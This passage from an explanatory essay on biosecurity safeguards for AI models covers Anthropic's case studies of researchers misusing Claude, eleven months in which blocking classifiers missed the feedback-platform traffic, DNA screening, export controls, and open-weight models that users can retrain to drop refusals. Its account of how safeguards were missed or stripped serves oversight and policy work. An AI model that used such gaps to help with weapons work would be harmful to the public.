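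All the researchers were using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and some had concealed who they were. Koblentz thinks this could mean they wanted to keep weapons work secret, or simply that they wanted the best available tool for their careers. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help their American and European colleagues get.

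Researchers themselves can also fail to see the harm in their work. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone who knew such a scientist's intentions perfectly would have found nothing wrong with them.

We can learn little about novices from these cases. The people involved had scientific training, and several had institutional support, so they already knew many of the questions to ask. Anthropic says that its biology classifier is mainly meant to stop novices from getting help with known, potentially catastrophic weapons, and that it mostly did not interfere in the last two cases, which were of a different kind. The company concluded that classifiers are not enough for advanced work and that verified access is the safest way to offer help with it.

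A novice may be easier to recognise in some ways. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, and a person who relies on a model to point out what is missing has to reveal something about the project. But a novice's questions may be so basic that they look like a student's.

The absence of novices from the five cases also doesn't show that novices aren't trying. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and a beginner whom the classifier stopped at the first question would not have been notable. We don't know how many cases the company missed. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar count of suspected novices, even without details of what they asked, would be more useful for judging the meta-knowledge barrier than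 five more case studies about scientists.

### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard can also fail because nobody notices that it is off. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the people CB-1 is meant to cover.

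The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the testing. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both good and harm, but no clearly concerning misuse.

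That is fairly reassuring, though a search for harmful content could miss a plan made of harmless-looking parts. Anthropic notes that most of the conversations were short, which leaves less room for such a plan, but one person could have spread it across many conversations.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic stopped this within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

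Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap increased real-world risk, but discovering the gap made it think similar problems were more likely to exist. It also raised its February rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered the feedback platforms in that assessment. The people assessing the safeguards had a meta-knowledge gap of their own, since they could have found out within the company whether the classifiers covered contractors but did not know to ask.

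### Measures outside the conversation

Some safeguards don't require anyone to interpret a conversation. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with sequences of concern and check who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague, and no matter how innocent each question sounded.

DNA screening is most useful when its failures are unrelated to those of the AI company's safeguards. If a classifier stops 90% of attempts and screening independently stops 80% of the rest, 2% get past both (0.1 × 0.2). Two classifiers trained on similar examples would probably miss many of the same attempts. Screening practice varies between suppliers and countries, though, and Gounder counts it among the gaps in current protection. Screening also has to improve as models do, since models already do fairly well in SecureBio's test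 of evading it.

Export controls apply at borders. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps common lists of materials, equipment and technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, and its members require licences to export them. Officials usually still have to judge what the buyer intends, but they can ask for documents and refuse a shipment. Controls hinder a foreign weapons programme more than they hinder somebody who can buy what they need at home.

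International law offers weaker safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectorate like the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and kept its weapons programme anyway. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspectors would also face a version of the AI companies' problem, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Still, they could do far more than a classifier can, such as interview staff, examine records and return later.

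Independent testers assess the model instead of the user. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the five cases, but said that no US government policy requires developers to have frontier models assessed for biological risks. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports but did not do so for the August report.

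Outside testers who start with a vague goal and no specialist questions, as two pandemic experts did with GPT-6.2 Astra, can find out how much advice a model volunteers. Their findings would help a company decide whether its classifiers need to check for unsolicited advice as well as answers to dangerous questions, though testers can't say what a particular user will do with the model.

### Models that anyone can download

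Most of these safeguards depend on the model running on its developer's computers. If people can download a model and run it themselves, the developer can't monitor their accounts, verify who they are, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply. Independent testing is therefore especially valuable for such models, and it has to happen before release.

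OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in 2025. To see what others might achieve by modifying them, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that the result was still below its High capability threshold. A more capable model could fail the same test, and its developer would then have to keep it private or find a way to make it safer.

One possible safeguard is to leave hazardous biology out of the training data. This would hinder someone who needs a particular fact more than someone who needs to know what they have overlooked, because spotting gaps in a plan is partly a general skill. Anthropic's research on distillation (training one model on another's answers) suggests how general such abilities can be. A distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, and the original model's safeguards do not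 transfer with those abilities. Anthropic accuses several competitors of distilling Claude without permission, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising this danger, but the finding is plausible.

Openly downloadable models also have large benefits. Researchers can study them closely, hospitals can run them without sending patients' data to a company, and people in countries that the leading companies don't serve can use them. The case for restricting a particular model should depend on how much it adds to what is already available. If downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, safeguards on the closed ones give governments and DNA suppliers those months to improve physical protections, which will still work after a capable model is public.

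### What to publish

In 2003 the editors of several leading scientific journals agreed that they might need to change or reject a paper if its potential for harm outweighed its value to society. They expected to do this rarely, because other scientists can't check or build on results they haven't seen.

Meta-knowledge needs particular care because people can pass much of it on as a checklist that readers can use without practice. Such a list may look harmless because every item is an ordinary question with a public answer. Once published, it may also enter the training data of models that anyone can download, and people who never saw the list could then get its questions from those models.

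The problem affects defensive work too. Someone who explains exactly why a past programme failed, or which of a model's omissions ruined a plan, tells the next attacker what to correct. A benchmark that scores models on the considerations they raise needs a list of those considerations, which the people who run it have to keep private.

But if a company won't say what a barrier consists of, outsiders can't check its claim that the barrier remains high. A company could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Researchers can often publish a study's design, number of participants, scores and uncertainty, and let a few vetted specialists see the rest. These should include some who expect to disagree with the researchers. The specialists can then say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion without disclosing what it contains.
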